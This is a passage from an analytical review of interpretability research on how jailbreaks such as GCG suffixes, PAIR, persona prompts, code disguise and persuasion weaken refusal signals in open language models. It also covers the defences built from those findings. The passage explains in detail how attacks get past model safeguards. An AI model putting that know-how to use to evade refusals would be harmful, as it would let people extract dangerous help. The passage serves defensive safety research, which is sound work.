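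This intervention only returns the refusal signal to its usual level for harmful requests. If a jailbreak had left the signal at that level, resetting it would have changed little. The result is therefore better evidence than ordinary steering that these jailbreaks depend on a weaker signal. With ordinary steering, a strong enough push along the refusal direction makes a model refuse almost anything, so it would also stop a jailbreak that had worked in some other way.

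Experiments have tested the link between the refusal signal and the model's reply in both directions. Ablating the signal on plain harmful requests makes models answer them, and restoring it during a jailbreak makes the attack fail. In Llama 3 8B, harmless requests don't sit near zero on the refusal direction, so a jailbreak would need to lower the signal to the harmless level rather than remove it.

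The restoration's other effects are less clear. According to the paper's appendix, restoring the signal barely changed scores on a general-knowledge test and a conversation test. That would be surprising, because Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction. But the rows in the table of scores are labeled as ablation, the opposite intervention, so the scores may describe either one.

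### Training models to refuse when the signal is weak

Both studies used the drop in the refusal signal to design a defence. Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from their hidden states half the time. The average success rate of the four attacks fell from 17% to 8% on Llama 3 8B, from 71% to 18% on Mistral 7B, and from 35% to 9% on Gemma 7B.

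Ordinary refusal training on the same data only lowered the rates to 17%, 42% and 26%, so removing the direction during training clearly helped. However, an existing method lowered them to 9%, 27% and 12% without using the refusal direction. It trains the model against input noise optimised to make harmful replies as likely as possible. Protection against jailbreaks is therefore only indirect evidence that the attacks work by weakening this one signal. Some GCG prompts still succeeded after the new training, often by getting the model to reply in another language or in slang. The researchers suggest computing the direction from more varied prompts.

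Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions, and trained the model to refuse even after a reply had begun harmfully. On Llama 3 8B, this cut GCG's success rate from 24% to 2%, and the success rate of an attack that disguises requests as code from 87.1% to 0.2%. The code attack still worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B.

Neither half of this training was enough on its own. When the training used only the removal or only the harmful openings, GCG succeeded 50% of the time on Llama 3 8B, more often than before any training. These figures come from 100 requests, but the gap between 50% and 2% is large. Protecting the refusal direction alone didn't protect the model from GCG, even though GCG prompts weaken that direction. The combined training also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 6.89 to 5.94, and the model refused 29%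 of a set of harmless requests chosen to look harmful.

### From a probe's reading to the words of the reply

*JailbreakLens* follows the signal closer to the output and examines which parts of the network promote words of agreement or refusal. It covers seven jailbreak methods on five models (two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, and two sizes of Vicuna 1.5). The researchers had GPT-4 turn harmful AdvBench requests into harmless ones, for example by changing "steal" to "protect", and trained probes to distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones. On Llama 2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from around layer 10 onwards.

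A probe's direction has as many coordinates as a hidden state, so the researchers could pass it through the model's final step, which turns hidden states into scores for words. For two of their three kinds of probe, the harmless end of the direction favoured words such as "Sure" and the harmful end favoured words such as "cannot" and "Sorry". They then scored each attention head and feed-forward block by how much its output directly raised a refusing word over an agreeing one:

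$$s = o \cdot w_{\text{refuse}} - o \cdot w_{\text{agree}}$$

Here $o$ is the component's output, and each $w$ is the vector the model uses to score that word. For Llama 2 7B, the words were "Sorry" and "Sure".

Only a few components, mostly in the later layers, had large scores. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing words on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing words on harmless ones. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna 7B. Both models started from the same pretrained Llama 2, so pretraining may have largely fixed the heads' roles before either model learned to refuse.

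The table shows the activity of the refusal head and the agreement head in Llama 2 7B on successful jailbreaks. For the refusal head, a value of 1 is its normal activity on harmful requests. For the agreement head, it is the normal activity on harmless requests.

| Prompt | Kind of jailbreak | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | none | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless request | none | −0.08 | 1.00 |
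| GCG | optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | rewriting by another model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | evolved from handwritten prompts | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzz | altered handwritten templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception | stories within stories | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | request hidden in another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | encoded request in a coding task | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The measurements in *JailbreakLens* only partly support its conclusion that every jailbreak method suppresses the refusal components and strengthens the agreement ones. The agreement head was more active on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful requests in all 35 combinations of model and method. But the refusal head stayed at 98% or more of its normal activity in eight of those combinations, including GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 7B and four of the seven methods on Vicuna 7B.

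The GCG result can be reconciled with the fall on Qwen 1.8B, because the refusal signal could fall even if the one head studied in *JailbreakLens* kept working normally. *JailbreakLens* follows that head's effect on one pair of words, while Arditi and colleagues measured the whole hidden state and eight heads, using a different model and suffix. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) likewise argues that some features of harm survive a jailbreak.

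Some jailbroken replies begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal signal was strong while the model wrote its first few words and faded before the model began to help. A measurement at the template-end position, just before the reply starts, can't detect that later change, so it would show a strong refusal signal for a jailbreak that went on to succeed.

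#### How strong is the correlation?

For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers compared the probe's estimate that the prompt was safe with the difference between the agreement head's activity and the refusal head's. The correlation ranged from 0.64 on Vicuna 7B to 0.79 on Llama 2 7B, so the difference in the heads' activity accounts for 41–62% of the variance in the probe's estimates.

Part of this correlation follows from the method. The heads add their outputs to the hidden state that the probe reads, and the researchers chose the scoring words using the probes' directions. A head that pushes towards "Sure" will therefore tend to shift the probe's estimate towards safe, whether or not the model's decision depends on that head. The correlation also combines seven kinds of jailbreak, so it may partly reflect differences between them.

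*JailbreakLens* reports no experiment that switches off either head or restores its normal output. The scores also measure only a head's direct effect on the words. An early head that detects harm and passes the information to later blocks could be essential to refusal and still score close to zero. This may be one reason most of the important components appeared in later layers.

### How much of the chain have researchers tested?

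The evidence is strongest for the last step, in which a weaker refusal signal leads the model to answer. Researchers have removed the signal and restored it, and the models' behaviour changed as expected both times. The evidence for the first step is also good when the jailbreak is a machine-optimised suffix, but the blocking and copying experiments were run on only one model, with 2 billion parameters.

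The evidence that a change in attention weakens the refusal signal is more indirect. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) identifies attention heads that attend less to a harmful request as the model's reasoning gets longer, and finds that ablating them weakens the refusal component more than ablating random heads does. This suggests that these heads help maintain the signal. But ablating a head removes everything it does, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of its attention to the request.

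*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) tests a head in another way, by replacing its output during a refused prompt with its output during a jailbreak while keeping the other components as they were. A similar swap on the two heads in *JailbreakLens* would show whether they affect the model's reply or only correlate with it.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to attend to a request in the same way with and without a jailbreak or other misleading text around it. Across five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, this improved resistance to jailbreaks the most of the methods they compared. Training them to match hidden states instead did about as well, within the margin of error.

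This supports a role for attention in newer models and in jailbreaks other than optimised suffixes. However, training to stabilise attention also changes the hidden states, where the researchers find that the two methods act through a shared pathway. The improvement could therefore come from changes other than the heads' renewed attention to the request. For persona prompts, fiction and persuasion, the evidence that a weaker refusal signal matters is more direct than the evidence for how the wording weakens it.

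## Do different jailbreaks shift the model in the same way?

Different jailbreaks shift the hidden state in partly similar directions, but researchers disagree about whether this means they work in the same way. Ball and colleagues (2024, expanded 2026) subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak from a model's hidden states, and the model then refused most jailbreaks of other types. They concluded that the types share an underlying mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues concluded the opposite in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), because probes trained to predict the success of some attacks often failed on others. The experiments don't fully support either conclusion, and the two sets of results can both be right.

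### How similar are the jailbreak vectors?

Ball and colleagues used seven chat models from 2023 and 2024. Four were easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. On each, 12 to 14 of the 26 jailbreak types worked well enough to give a meaningful vector. The other three models, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, resisted most of the older jailbreaks. The researchers added a newer jailbreak for these models that combines a hypothetical scenario, rules against refusing and an optimised suffix. It succeeded on 78% to 95% of the 352 harmful requests.

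On the four easier models, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine similarity, and each model's average was between 0.49 and 0.66. The vectors were most alike on Qwen and Vicuna 13B, the two largest. If each vector were the sum of a part shared by all jailbreaks and a perpendicular part of its own, these averages would mean the shared part made up about half to two thirds of the vector's squared length.

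Some of this similarity could come from the way the researchers build the vectors. Each one is the average state under a jailbreak minus the same average state for plain requests. Suppose that the averages for two jailbreaks, $a$ and $b$, and the average for plain requests, $c$, were equally long and at right angles to each other. The two jailbreaks would then have nothing in common, but their vectors would still have a cosine of one half:

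$$\cos(a-c,\; b-c) = \frac{(a-c)\cdot(b-c)}{\lVert a-c\rVert \, \lVert b-c\rVert} = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{2\lVert c\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The real averages are unlikely to be arranged so neatly, but the example shows that a similarity of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean a shared effect. The Italian control's vector was also built by subtracting the same kind of plain English requests. It was clearly less similar to the successful jailbreaks' vectors than they were to each other, so the subtraction alone probably doesn't explain their similarity. But nearly all the successful jailbreaks add text around the request, and a translation doesn't, so the extra similarity could come from added instructions in general. Vectors built from the near-copies that rarely succeed, such as the version of the rules that permits refusal, would test this.

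Much of each shift is also specific to the type of jailbreak. In the 2024 version of the study, Ball and colleagues ran PCA on individual shifts from four models and found that shifts from the same type clustered together. Even GCG's shifts formed a cluster, although its suffixes differed from one request to the next. In the PCA plots for the Vicuna models, jailbreaks that used style rules fell near each other, as did those that used fictional framings.

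### Subtracting one jailbreak's vector from another

For the main experiment, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful prompts of each type, none of which they had used to build the vectors. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and subtracted one at a time from the hidden states at every token position in a layer near the middle of the model. A judge model and the researchers then checked the replies.

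Every prompt in this test had succeeded before, so the success rate started at 100%. Averaged over all types, it fell to 2.28% on Vicuna 13B, 2.44% on Vicuna 7B, 0.11% on Qwen and 4.53% on MPT. With a random vector, it was still 57% to 71%. The GCG vector stopped every jailbreak on the three models where the researchers built one, even though it comes from gibberish-like suffixes and the other prompts are ordinary English. The results on Qwen were almost the same at a higher sampling temperature.

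A few combinations of vector and jailbreak worked badly. On MPT, for example, the vector from prompts asking for an encyclopaedia article failed to stop 11 of 20 jailbreaks that banned punctuation and long words. But no vector left more than 14% of jailbreaks working on average, which is far below the rate for the random vector.

The pattern also held on the more resistant models, although these tests used fewer prompts. With jailbreak vectors, between 0% and 5% of the previously successful prompts still worked on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and between 9% and 18% still worked on Llama 3.2 3B. With random vectors, 80%, 85% and 57% still worked on the three models, respectively.

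The researchers then reversed the experiment by adding the vectors while the models processed plain harmful requests. The models answered between 27% and 93% of 70 requests, depending on the model and the vector, compared with 0% to 19% with a random vector. Only judge models scored these replies, and the researchers used the higher of two judges' scores, so the absolute rates may be too high. But the gap between jailbreak vectors and random ones is too large for that to explain.

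These experiments scale the vectors to one length, so they compare the directions of the original shifts and not their sizes. This may be one reason a vector can do better than the jailbreak it comes from. On Qwen, for example, prompts that place the request among poetry tasks succeeded on 30% of requests, but adding their vector got the model to answer 84% of the test requests.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images and text. At the three settings tested, adding a jailbreak direction made the model answer 68% to 80% of the requests it had previously refused, while adding a random direction made it answer under 2%. A direction computed from one category of harm also worked as a defence in four others. This shows transfer between categories of harm, but it doesn't show that a direction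 transfers between kinds of jailbreak.

#### What does the steering cost?

Ball and colleagues tested the steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna models and MPT, by up to 5 on the Llama models, and by 16 on Qwen. Among the four easier models, the vectors also stopped jailbreaks most completely on Qwen, so part of that success may come from steering that was too strong for normal use. The researchers expect that tuning the strength and the layer would reduce the loss of accuracy.

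### Does a larger fall in harmfulness mean more success?

Jailbreaks might all work by making the model represent the request as less harmful. Ball and colleagues tested this with a harmfulness vector, the average difference in hidden states between harmful questions and closely matched harmless ones. Adding this vector made the models refuse innocent questions about gardening and job hunting, so it may measure refusal as well as harm.

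On plain harmful requests, the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states and the harmfulness vector rose steeply towards the end. Every type of jailbreak made it lower at that point on Vicuna 13B, and the other models showed similar patterns. The reductions were largest on Vicuna 13B and much smaller on MPT. The jailbreak vectors also pointed away from the harmfulness vector, except on MPT.

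Jailbreaks that lowered the cosine more did not consistently succeed more often. The poetry tasks caused one of the largest falls but succeeded on only 33% of requests on Vicuna 13B and 30% on Qwen. A persona prompt that casts the model as an evil confidant lowered the cosine less on Qwen but succeeded 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues infer that reduced harmfulness is probably not the only way jailbreaks succeed.

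This comparison is weaker than it looks because the falls in cosine are averaged over successful prompts only, while the success rates count every attempt. If poetry prompts worked whenever they lowered the cosine far enough, and did so for a third of requests, the successful prompts would show a large average fall but the success rate would still be 33%. To test whether the fall matters, researchers would need to compare successful and failed prompts of the same type, as Lin and colleagues did for three other attacks.

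### What is left without the harmfulness component?

Projecting the harmfulness direction out of the jailbreak vectors only slightly reduced their similarity to each other, but it made steering with them much less effective on Vicuna 13B. The average jailbreak success rate after steering rose from 2.28% to 47.95% on that model, compared with a rise from 4.53% to 6.57% on MPT 7B.

A fair comparison measures the share of the jailbreak vector's advantage over a random vector that is lost when the harmfulness component is removed. This share is $(r-j)/(n-j)$, where $j$ is the success rate that remains with the jailbreak vector, $r$ is the rate with the harmfulness component removed, and $n$ is the rate with a random vector. The last column of the table gives this share, calculated from the figures that Ball and colleagues report.

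| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% | 69% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% | 48% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% | 3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 18.8%* | 85.3% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% | 49% |

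\* The paper's summary gives 35.37% for Llama 3 8B, the same figure it gives for Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error. The separate results for the two vectors on Llama 3 8B average 18.75%.

The harmfulness component accounts for most of the advantage on three models, about half on two, and little on the other two. It also matters more for some vectors than for others. On Qwen, almost no jailbreaks still worked with the full encyclopaedia vector, but 85% did when the component was removed, which is worse than random. With the vector for the ban on long words, only 3% still worked even without the component. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central part of what jailbreaks share on almost all the models, but not the only part.

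### Does transfer imply a shared mechanism?

The argument is weakest where it infers a shared mechanism from transfer. Subtracting a vector that opposes refusal may restore refusal regardless of how the jailbreak removed it, so a vector could transfer between jailbreaks that work through different mechanisms.

Subtracting one jailbreak's shift can defeat another jailbreak even when the two shifts are perpendicular. The made-up model from the discussion of refusal directions gives an example. It refuses whenever the two coordinates of a hidden state add up to more than 8, and a harmful request has the hidden state (6, 5). One jailbreak shifts this state by (−5, 0) to (1, 5), and another shifts it by (0, −4) to (6, 1). The sums are 6 and 7, so the model answers in both cases. Subtracting the first shift from (6, 1) gives (11, 1), with a sum of 12, and subtracting the second shift from (1, 5)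 gives (1, 9), with a sum of 10, so the model refuses in both cases.

Both jailbreaks lower the sum, but calling that their shared mechanism adds little to the observation that both stop the model from refusing.

Other experiments show that a vector can stop many jailbreaks even if it contains no information about them. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that adding one refusal vector made models refuse every malicious prompt in most of its tests, across different jailbreak attacks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* computed a refusal direction from plain harmful and harmless prompts and amplified it in Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention blocks, whenever a probe detected harm. It tested this against three families of jailbreak and against GCG, whose success rate fell from 22% to 6% on 100 prompts. If a direction computed without any jailbreaks can stop several kinds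 of them, the fact that a vector derived from one jailbreak also stops another isn't strong evidence that the two work alike.

#### How far do the controls answer this?

The test with a random vector rules out the idea that any disturbance of the same size would stop the jailbreaks, but it doesn't rule out a general push towards refusal as the explanation, since a random vector will be almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. The effect of a random vector also varies a lot between jailbreaks. On Qwen, it left 95% of the evil-confidant prompts working but only 15% of those that ask for examples in a data format. On Vicuna 13B, it stopped all the prompts of one type because the model produced only a line break.

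Ball and colleagues used the Italian and happiness vectors only to compare cosines and report no steering results for them. Even if steering with these vectors failed to stop jailbreaks, the result would be inconclusive, because neither vector necessarily opposes refusal.

The projection test is much closer to what is needed, because it removes the component that most obviously pushes towards refusal and checks whether the vectors still transfer. On the Vicuna models and Llama 2 13B, about 70% of the advantage disappears, which suggests that much of the transfer came from this push. Some of the advantage remains on every model. It could come from another mechanism the jailbreaks share, or from more of the same push, since one difference in means may not contain everything that controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that switch refusal on and off in newer models,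 and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a single harmfulness direction may miss part of what they wanted to remove.

This matters most on MPT, where removing the component changed almost nothing. Jailbreaks may work differently on MPT, or MPT's harmfulness vector may be a poor one. In the published example, adding the vector while MPT answered a question about peaceful protest made it decline to take sides in one sentence, then give a normal list of suggestions. The Vicuna models and Qwen refused fully in the corresponding examples. If the vector barely captures refusal on MPT, projecting it out would leave the push intact.

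A more direct check would be to subtract the jailbreak vectors while the models answer harmless requests, but Ball and colleagues don't report doing this. If the models refused many of those requests, that would suggest that subtracting the vectors simply makes them refuse. If they kept answering harmless requests but refused jailbroken ones, the subtraction would have to be undoing something more specific.

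The restoration experiment by Yu and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because it returned the refusal signal only to its usual level for harmful requests. Its success against four attacks is better evidence that jailbreaks share a last step, where they succeed because the refusal signal is too weak. They may still weaken the signal in different ways.

### Do probes recognise jailbreaks they weren't trained on?

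In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch and colleagues asked what separates jailbreaks that succeed from those that fail. They put 300 harmful requests into 36 forms (the original wording and 35 attacks), for a total of 10,800 attempts. They ran these on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and used a judge model to label each reply. Then they trained probes to predict success from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model wrote anything.

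The three kinds of probe compared were a linear probe, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a small transformer. The MLP is a small neural network that can also pick up patterns that no single direction captures. On new prompts that used attacks from the training data, all three probes were between 70% and 89% accurate. Guessing would give about 50%, because the training and test prompts included equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreaks overall.

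Kirch and colleagues next took the most successful attacks, left one out of the training data at a time, and tested the probes on the omitted attack. The table gives the average accuracy for the linear and MLP probes.

| Model | Linear, known attacks | Linear, new attack | MLP, known attacks | MLP, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% | 75% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% | 86% | 55% |
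| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 41% | 81% | 51% |

Accuracy dropped on every model, though much less on Ministral, which the researchers describe as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt, but add that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

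The drop has at least two other possible causes. One is that a probe trained on many attacks may learn to recognise the attack instead of whatever makes it succeed. On Llama 3.1 8B, half of the attacks succeeded 4% of the time or less, while the most successful one worked about 40% of the time. A probe that recognised the few successful attacks by their wording would often be right on new prompts from those attacks, but of little use on an attack that wasn't in its training data. The clusters in the 2024 PCA maps suggest that the type of jailbreak is easy to read from the hidden state.

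The accuracy figures for new attacks are also hard to compare with 50%, because most of these tests appear to use all 300 prompts of the left-out attack without balancing successes and failures. No attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be at least 86% accurate, compared with 64% for the linear probe. On Ministral, the best attack succeeded over 90% of the time, so a probe that tended to predict success would have high accuracy on that attack. The wording of a new attack may move all its prompts across the probe's threshold, while the successful ones still score higher than the failed ones. An AUROC for each left-out attack would show whether the successful prompts tend to score higher, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

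### Do the probes find features that affect the reply?

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. They pushed the hidden states in a middle layer towards or away from what a probe classed as a successful jailbreak, using settings that hardly affected MMLU scores. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak.

Without an intervention, the five models answered 21.0% of these requests on average. Pushing towards success raised the average to 41.0% with the MLP probe and 27.8% with the linear probe. Pushing away from success lowered it to 4.8% with the MLP probe and 15.2% with the linear probe. For comparison, fine-tuning the models to refuse lowered it to 11.8%.

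The averages combine very different results across models. The defensive push with the MLP reduced harmful answers from 45 to 1 on Ministral and from 21 to 0 on Gemma, but only from 11 to 9 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 14 to 12 on Qwen.

The researchers argue from the MLP's advantage that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear, and that methods based on a single direction miss them. The evidence is mixed. Linear probes predicted success about as well as the other probes on known attacks, and often better on new ones. The MLP's advantage in steering also depended on the setup. It appeared in the main results, which use probes trained on hidden states averaged over all layers. With probes trained on the middle layer alone, the linear push raised the rate of harmful answers to 33.4%, and the MLP push raised it only to 22.0%. The linear probe was also slightly better as a defence. The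 researchers didn't apply the same limit on lost MMLU accuracy in these middle-layer tests, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

None of these interventions tests the claim that attacks use separate mechanisms. The probes behind the main results were trained on all types of attack together, and the test requests contained no attack. If one such probe can change how a model answers plain requests, that is at least as consistent with a shared mechanism for compliance as with many separate ones. An experiment equivalent to Ball and colleagues' would train a probe on one family of attacks and use it to defend against another.

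### Can both results be true?

The two studies measure different things: a jailbreak vector captures the average change when a jailbreak is added to a request, while a success probe captures what differs between attempts that work and attempts that don't. All jailbreaks may weaken refusal to some extent, while what determines whether a particular persona prompt or suffix weakens it enough may vary by attack. In that case, the vectors would transfer across attacks but the probes would not.

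Different routes could also lead to the same shift. Ben-Tov and colleagues contrast the general directions that Ball and colleagues and others extract with their own account of GCG, in which the suffix crowds out the request. A persona prompt might weaken the refusal signal without crowding out the request. *NeuroBreak* describes one expert who compared attacks using a visual analysis tool. The expert concluded that three attacks that put a template before the request exploit the same failure in the model's defences, while rewritten requests get past them in another way. This is a single person's case study, so it is more useful as a hypothesis than as evidence.

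*HARC*, from July 2026, gives the clearest evidence that jailbreaks shift the model in different ways. It measures successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B along two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. A persona prompt lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal high. PAIR's rewritten requests did the reverse. An attack that disguises the request as code lowered both signals, which put its prompts close to harmless ones. The paper reports similar patterns on Qwen 2.5 7B. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues had found that persuasion could make the model represent a harmful request as harmless, while other jailbreaks mainly suppressed refusal.

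The result for PAIR seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that successful PAIR prompts move the hidden state against the refusal direction. The choice of layer may explain the difference. In *HARC*, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and separate clearly only in later ones, and the three patterns come from layer 27. Where the two directions nearly coincide, a fall in either signal would look like a fall in both. Ball and colleagues took their vectors from the middle of each model, so they may have measured the jailbreaks where they look more alike than in later layers. Their test of other layers is inconclusive. On Qwen1.5 14B, vectors from layer 25 left up to 28% of jailbreaks working, compared with almost none for layer 20, but vectors from layer 15 also did worse than those from layer 20. The weaker transfer at layer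 25 could mean that the jailbreaks have diverged by then, or only that steering there comes too late to change the reply.

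## Does a jailbroken model fail to see the harm, or see it and answer anyway?

Some jailbreaks seem to weaken a model's refusal while leaving its internal signal of harm in place, and others make a harmful request resemble a harmless one. Early studies reached different conclusions about which happens, partly because many of them used the same direction in the hidden states to measure both harm and refusal. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues measured them separately by comparing hidden states at the last token of the user's text and at the last template token. Their results suggest that the model often represents the request as harmful but answers anyway, though less often when the jailbreak works by persuasion.

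Here, a model "registers harm" when the request's hidden state lies on the harmful side of a direction or boundary that researchers have built from other prompts. If the state stays on that side under a jailbreak, a detector that reads hidden states can block the request even though the model would answer it. The detector will miss the request if the jailbreak has moved the state to the harmless side.

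### Vicuna under two jailbreaks

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued that a jailbroken model still registers the harm. They paired 64 harmful AdvBench commands with 64 harmless instructions from chatbot conversations and ran PCA on the differences between each pair's hidden states. In Vicuna 13B, the resulting direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy.

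The researchers then added one of two jailbreaks, either an instruction to open with a willing phrase or an optimised suffix. Vicuna refused 99% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, 65% with the willing opening and 16% with the suffix. The direction's accuracy stayed above 90% under both jailbreaks, so they concluded that something other than a failure to recognise harm must have led Vicuna to answer.

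Accuracy can stay high even when the harm signal weakens. Suppose harmful requests normally score 10 on the direction and harmless ones 0, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 6. The two groups are still perfectly separate, at 4 and −6, but the jailbroken harmful requests are now closer to ordinary harmless requests than to ordinary harmful ones.

Zou and colleagues also strengthened or suppressed activity along the direction depending on its current value, so that the response would depend more on how the model had represented the request. Refusals under the suffix rose from 16% to 83%, and the model still followed 92% of harmless instructions. However, adding the direction to every request raised refusals to 81% while the model followed the same share of harmless instructions, so the increase could have occurred even if the suffix had erased the harm signal.

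Ball and colleagues objected that two jailbreaks were too few. They found lower similarity to a harmfulness vector across many more types of jailbreak, which suggests that the harm signal does weaken.

### What the closing template tokens do

Zhao and colleagues first left out the closing template tokens when prompting Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, so that each model began its reply straight after the user's last word. Refusals of AdvBench requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2 7B, and from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 7B. The researchers infer that the refusal signal may not form until the model processes these tokens.

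Input without a template is also unusual. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so text that merely continued the user's message would count as a failure to refuse. But their published examples include real answers, such as a fake news article about a political candidate.

### Requests where harm and refusal come apart

If refusal forms at the template tokens, the hidden state at the user's last token might hold something else. To find out what, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Llama 3, for example, refused a question about how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. They used their nearest-centre score at each position and layer to see whether the hidden states for these exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

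On average, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful centre at the instruction-end position, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless centre. At the template-end position, these exceptions were grouped with prompts that had received the same response. This grouping by response appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. The researchers also tested the two tokens before the instruction end and every template token after it, but only the instruction-end position grouped both kinds of exception by harmfulness on all three models.

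The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers seem to have used different harmful requests at the two positions. For the end of the instruction, they could use requests that the model answers when the template tokens are missing, which were easy to find in the same collections as the refused requests. With the template in place, the models refused almost everything in those collections, so the researchers added requests from another collection, SORRY-Bench. Requests from the same collection tend to be alike, which could account for part of the reversal.

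A further analysis measures the same requests at both positions. It averages the nearest-centre score $s$ over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^{(l)}\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{inst}}\big), \qquad \Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^{(l)}\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{temp}}\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{inst}}$ is the hidden state at the end of the instruction, $h_{\text{temp}}$ is the hidden state at the end of the template, and each score uses the centres for its own position. A request with a positive harm score falls with the harmful prompts, and one with a positive refusal score falls with the refused prompts. The harmless requests that Llama 2 refused had clearly negative harm scores, while many of the harmful requests that it answered had positive harm scores.

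### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Subtracting one centre from the other at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and doing the same at the end of the template gives a refusal direction. Their cosine similarity averages only about 0.1. Yet adding either one to Llama 3's hidden states made the model refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

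Since both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals can't show what either one represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task, which they call reply inversion, in which more perceived harm should make the model agree instead of refuse. They follow each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical result on Qwen2.

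| Request | Normal answer | Change to the hidden states | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly |

In both cases, the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm and the refusal direction does not. Llama 3 behaved similarly, although the researchers had to reword the question for it because models sometimes responded to the original request instead.

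The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added only to the earlier tokens. The opposite results could therefore come partly from where the researchers intervened.

A separate test avoids this problem by taking directions from several positions and applying each to the tokens before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the most answers on both Qwen2 and Llama 3, which supports the claim that this direction represents harm. The test is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because later parts of the model may respond to that direction only at the template tokens.

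The harmfulness direction also varies with the kind of harm. On Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting this category's own direction made the model call all the hateful or violent test requests harmless, while subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32%. A request can therefore get a low harm score because the reference prompts didn't cover its kind of harm.

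### How often does the harm signal survive a jailbreak?

Zhao and colleagues computed both scores for three kinds of jailbreak: GCG suffixes, persuasive rewriting, and templates such as a long persona description. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative but sometimes left the harm score high. Persuasion sometimes made the harm score negative too.

The best figures on how often this happens come from Latent Guard, a detector that the researchers built from the harm score. It labels a prompt harmful if the score is positive and harmless if it is negative. When all the test prompts are harmful, its accuracy is the share it labels harmful. The table gives this share for prompts that the models answered.

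| Harmful prompts that the model answered | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

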